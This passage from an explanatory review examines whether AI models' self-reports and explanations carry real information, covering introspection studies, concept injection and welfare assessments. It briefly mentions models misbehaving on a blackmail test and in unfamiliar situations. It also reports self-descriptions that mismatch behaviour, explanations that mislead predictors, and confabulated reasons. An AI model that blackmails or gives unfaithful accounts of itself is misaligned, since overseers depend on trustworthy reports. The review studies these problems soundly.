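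Anthropic calls such agreement modest evidence and does not treat the probes as evidence of experience. Its best support for the probes is that adding the emotion directions to activations shifts the model's preferences and behaviour. This shows that the representations affect what the model does, but not that the model uses them when it describes itself.

### What it costs to break the circle

The easiest remedy is to record the provenance of every report. An evaluator would note who wrote the questions, which models produced and graded the answers, where any labels came from, and which training documents cover the claim. Most of this requires only careful record-keeping, but identifying the training documents requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Anthropic published the constitution, so others can compare the model's answers with one important document. Even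 a developer with all the data cannot trace every influence, because influence functions give only estimates, and training on other subjects can change self-reports indirectly.

Researchers can check for circularity more directly by training a comparison model without the documents that describe the system. The forum post *Anthropic is taking AI welfare seriously* argues that researchers cannot effectively tell whether a modest self-description is an artefact of constitutional training or evidence of an internal state. Comparing the two models gives them a partial way to tell, provided that they measure behaviour as well as self-description.

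| Effect of adding the documents | Behaviour changes to match | Behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description changes to match | The documents may have made the description true | The model has probably learned to recite the description |
| Self-description stays the same | The model changed without describing the change | The documents are not the source of the self-description |

Kutasov and colleagues used such a baseline, which had the same ordinary chat training but skipped the documents. Their experiments mainly involved small and medium-sized models, but a second full training run of a frontier model would be expensive. The comparison is also increasingly hard to keep clean, because Anthropic released the constitution under terms that let anyone reuse it, and its text and discussions of it can now enter the training data of any company's models. Kutasov and colleagues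 avoided a similar problem by using models whose main training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail test, which is not possible with newer models.

Judges from outside Claude's model family make shared errors less likely. Human judges are slow, and an unreleased model's developer has to trust them with confidential material. Models from other companies are faster, but they were trained on much of the same public text and may miss some of the same problems Claude does. Evaluators can estimate the remaining bias by having people grade a random sample of the transcripts, including those that no model judge flagged.

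The most informative remedy is to use a self-description to predict behaviour that the training documents do not mention. Researchers have to search the documents to confirm that the behaviour is absent, and the test situations must differ from the training examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Publishing a good test also makes it less useful for later models, whose training data may describe it.

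Eleos's assessment of Mythos Preview includes both a failed and a successful prediction of this kind. In the failed one, the model said that it preferred creative and complex tasks, but when given a choice it did not pick them over concrete and simple ones. Anthropic had taken the model's responses at face value when it assessed task preferences, and had reported that the model preferred complex tasks.

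The successful prediction concerned "corporate positivity-speak", which one snapshot of the model had said, without prompting, it was reluctant to write. Eleos found that the model wrote such text without protest when instructed. When told that the user did not care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks, but not other mundane ones. Anthropic's description of Claude's nature in the constitution does not mention this reluctance, so the model is unlikely to have copied its report from there, and Eleos could check the report against the model's choices.

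## Do models' reports about themselves carry information that outsiders lack?

Claude Mythos Preview accurately reported that it was reluctant to write corporate positivity-speak, but an outsider might have guessed this, since many people dislike such writing and language models learn from human writing. A self-report is more useful than an informed guess only if the model has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks.

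An accurate report may also lack *causal grounding*, which means that the model would have given the same report even if the state it describes had been different. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by having two models predict the same model's behaviour. One task was to predict the second character of a model's answer if that model were given "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. If the model would say "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The researchers fine-tuned both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on such facts about Llama's answers. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time,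 and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%), so the advantage did not come from one model being more capable.

The models could still have been recalling memorised facts about themselves. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its behaviour on other questions. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time, although it had no further training in self-prediction.

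Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by internally working out "Togo" and then extracting the second letter. That would be privileged access, since GPT-4o cannot run Llama's computation. But, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can use Llama could get the same information by giving it the list of countries.

The design also leaves open whether Llama predicts itself better than GPT-4o does only because the two models are dissimilar. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random seed. They measured which of two nearly identical sentences each model considered more probable, and separately asked it which was more grammatical. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they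 match those of a very similar model. The models' answers did not, and a second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result.

This null result is only weak evidence against privileged access. A model's answers never correlated with its own probabilities above 0.25, so they carried little information about any model. A near twin also has nearly the same probabilities, so privileged access could add little. Finally, Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves poorly before such training. The two results are therefore compatible, but the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o would be more convincing if it had included a near twin of Llama.

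### Self-descriptions that fit other models

Predicting how often a model will give in to pressure or misuse a tool is more useful to developers than predicting the second letter of its answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine language models, three of them both with and without reasoning, to predict such rates on nine behavioural evaluations. For example, models estimated how often they would abandon a correct answer in various exam subjects when a user pushed back. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

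The table shows how well different answers predicted a model's measured behaviour, averaged over models and evaluations.

| Whose answers, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", given the questions | 0.28 |
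| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |

The comparison with the last row is unfair because averaging several models' answers removes some of their noise. A cleaner comparison uses one model's answers at a time. When models could see the test questions, a model's answers about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Models therefore seem to describe how AI assistants generally behave.

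A result like this means little where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation on tests of factual knowledge was specific to a model, compared with up to 97% on agentic tests of whether models follow a company's policies. Predictions were poor on the agentic tests too, but the models saw only the opening of each agentic task, so they may have failed because long interactions are hard to forecast. When the models saw the questions, their answers still had a small correlation of 0.12 with their own behaviour after accounting for how other models behaved. This could be self-knowledge or just a better reading of the questions.

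The one clear effect of asking about "you" was on evaluations of harmful behaviour, where models given only a description of the evaluation predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who can't measure a behaviour directly would do at least as well to ask the model about AI agents in general as to ask it about itself.

### Explaining one's own decisions

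A model's explanation of a particular decision may be more informative than its forecast of a rate. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each one. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The benefit of the explanation is the share of the possible improvement it delivers:

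gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

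To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had made the same decision. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Across all the families tested, the substituted explanations thus provided 88% to 95% of the original gain.

The remaining advantage is small but consistent. Some models could have drawn on their written reasoning, which the outsiders did not see, but the Gemma models produce none and still had an advantage. Two other explanations are still possible. The outsiders all came from other model families, so another model from the same family might have done as well as the model itself. And a model that associates age with heart disease will probably both mention age in its explanation and give it weight with the next patient, even if the explanation is not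 based on how the model reached its first decision.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ruled out such shared common sense by giving models random preferences. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character weighed five attributes, with weights drawn at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. The researchers then estimated each model's weights from its new choices and, in separate conversations, asked it to report them.

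The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at 0.10 and −0.01, so guessing cannot explain the result. The models also could not have inferred their weights by rereading their choices, because they made those choices in other conversations. Training them to report half the characters' weights raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

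Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning to choose in a certain way may have taught the models, as a side effect, to state the matching weights without looking inward. The models may also have learned facts about Macbeth rather than about themselves. The experiment establishes that the reports were accurate and not guesses, but it does not establish what caused them.

### Putting a known thought into the model

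An experimenter can establish a causal link between a model's internal state and its report by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. Lindsey did this with *concept injection*. To obtain a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations on the same request with other words in place of "bread". He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

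Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It had to report the injection before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept. None of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, which had no injection. This is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a correct report has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.20 / 0.03, or about 7. Failing to report a thought is much weaker evidence that there was none, because it happened in about 80% of injection trials and all control trials, a likelihood ratio of 0.8.

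Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The model did not say yes more often, which suggests that the vectors had not simply made it more inclined to say yes. Lindsey warns that the evidence supports only the model's detection of the injected concept and its naming of that concept. Other details, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense", may be made up.

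In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues traced how such detection works in the open model Gemma 3 27B. By default, later-layer features that they call gates promote the answer "No". Features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

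### An alarm or a view inward?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model introspects in a strong sense only if its report depends on something that cannot be recovered from the input and the model represents its internal state *as* its own. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever their size exceeded a threshold could detect injections reliably without meeting the second condition.

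Singh and colleagues found that success on one popular test does not show that a model has access to its own activations. In this test, researchers label sentences according to the model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label more. Simple classifiers that saw only the words' initial embeddings did as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

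Concept injection passes the first condition because the prompt is the same in every trial. To find out what the models detect, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on ordinary trials, but they also reported injected thoughts on gaslight trials. When the models could choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, they did not reliably distinguish the first two.

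This is good evidence that these models detect something unusual rather than injection specifically. The circuit in Gemma fits this, since it responds to disturbances in many directions. But the evidence does not show that the reports lack a causal link to the activations. Singh and colleagues also accept that a genuine inner monitor might identify what a thought is about without identifying where it came from. They could not test Claude Opus 4.1, which in another of Lindsey's experiments could copy out a sentence while naming an unrelated concept he had injected over the same words.

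*Counterfactual* self-reports, about what a model would do if someone altered it, face a further problem. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) argues that accuracy under one prompt cannot show that a report follows an internal state, because a mechanism that used only the prompt could give the same answers. In its experiments, three open models predicted what they would write if steered towards an emotion such as joy, with and without first seeing example answers produced by steering towards a different emotion. Each report's score was its word overlap with the answers for the wrong emotion minus its overlap with those for the right one, so a positive score meant more overlap with the wrong emotion. Scores were between −0.025 and −0.012 without the examples and rose to between 0.030 and 0.114 with them.

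The logical point is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence about introspection, because the models were not being steered when they reported, so there was no altered state to inspect. Even without misleading examples, the models' scores were just below zero. That indicates almost no knowledge of what they would write, since answers written under the right steering scored between −0.957 and −0.751. The proposed remedy is to keep the internal change fixed and vary the prompt. Macar and colleagues did something similar with actual injections. Detection still worked under several rewordings of the prompt, without false positives, but two other prompts, one of which did not mention injections, produced more false positives and fewer detections.

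### Training a model to explain its own features

Training might make models' reports more reliable. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models to describe sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B, using the features' existing labels as the correct answers. The table gives two scores, each out of 100. One measures how closely the descriptions of new features matched their labels, as judged by a language model. The other measures how well descriptions of ordinary activations predicted where Llama would have similar activations.

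| Model giving the descriptions | New features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The target beat a much larger model, so capability does not explain its success. Li, Guo and colleagues found similar advantages when the models predicted the effects of activation patching or of deleting part of the input. But the target did no better than its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, and aligning the activations removed most of the larger model's disadvantage on features. Every model received the same vector, so the target had no information that the others lacked. The target and its close relatives could use the vector more easily because they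 already processed activations in a compatible format.

The design also trains a copy of the target model to explain the target, which stays frozen, so the copy describes the model as it was before that training. The labels come from automated interpretability, so even explanations that matched them perfectly would be only as accurate as that method.

### Looking for a shared cause

In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, an accurate report could have come from the preferences that drove the choices or from a separately learned habit. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside a model to tell these apart. They trained Qwen3-32B on the same kind of choices, again without training it to report. Its reports became accurate well after its choices began to follow the intended weights. After 1,000 steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82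 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. By 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for reports.

The researchers trained 32 pairs of models, starting one model in each pair from each checkpoint. Both models learned to choose well according to the same new character's preferences, but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported those preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. In the models that reported accurately, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the others, reporting relied most on layer 38 but choosing relied most on layer 49, perhaps because the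 preferences were stored too late in the network for the reporting mechanism to use them.

Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the models directly. They kept the new training's changes to the weight matrices that mattered most for one task, switched off its changes to the rest, and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many matrices as less accurate ones to recover the same share of the training's effect. In a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, restricting training to roughly the first quarter to half of the layers made its reports much more accurate.

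This is the best evidence among these studies that an accurate report and the behaviour it describes can share a cause. But all the accurate reporters in the main comparison started from the later checkpoint, so some of the difference could come from the longer training. The two groups' similarities also overlap. If they were normally distributed with the reported spreads, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify about 31% of the accurate reporters and 10% of the others. Atkinson and colleagues accept that the method distinguishes groups better than individuals. They suggest that an accurate reporter with a low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but have some other cause.

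A shared cause is also not enough to meet Singh and colleagues' second condition. The network might store the fact that Gregor Samsa dislikes noisy washing machines and use it both to choose and to report. The report would then be grounded in the preference even though the model had not observed itself choosing.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because models are asked to report different kinds of facts. A model can compute the next country in a list while it answers, and an injected concept is present in its activations at that moment. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations is different, because no single run of the network represents it and the model may have nothing to read. The failures that Binder and colleagues found fit this explanation. Their models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, and Llama predicted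 whether it would give in to pushback slightly less well than GPT-4o did (74.5% against 76.5%). The preferences of Macbeth and Gregor Samsa are an intermediate case. They affect many choices, but a network can store them as just five weights, and even then Qwen3-32B took a long time to report them accurately.

How well a model reports on itself also depends on its training, including training unrelated to self-report. Macar and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 3.1 32B at successive stages of training. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, it claimed to detect injected thoughts more often without an injection than with one. It could distinguish the two cases only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Other training seems to suppress reports. When they removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations, detection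 rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect what a model has learned to say about itself.

Training a model to report its own behaviour can change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how they had behaved, and found that the models' reports then partly described their behaviour from before the fine-tuning. The improvement in the reports did not transfer broadly to other evaluations. Developers who use this method would have to measure the behaviour again after each round of training, which would already give them the information they wanted from the report. A model could also learn to recite facts about its behaviour, as it can learn a self-description from documents.

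Finally, a report can pass a test of causal grounding but fail a test of accuracy. In another of Lindsey's experiments, he forced Claude to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said it was an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the answer, Claude often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have a similar effect. Claude's report therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as grounding requires, but the report was still false because Lindsey had chosen the word.
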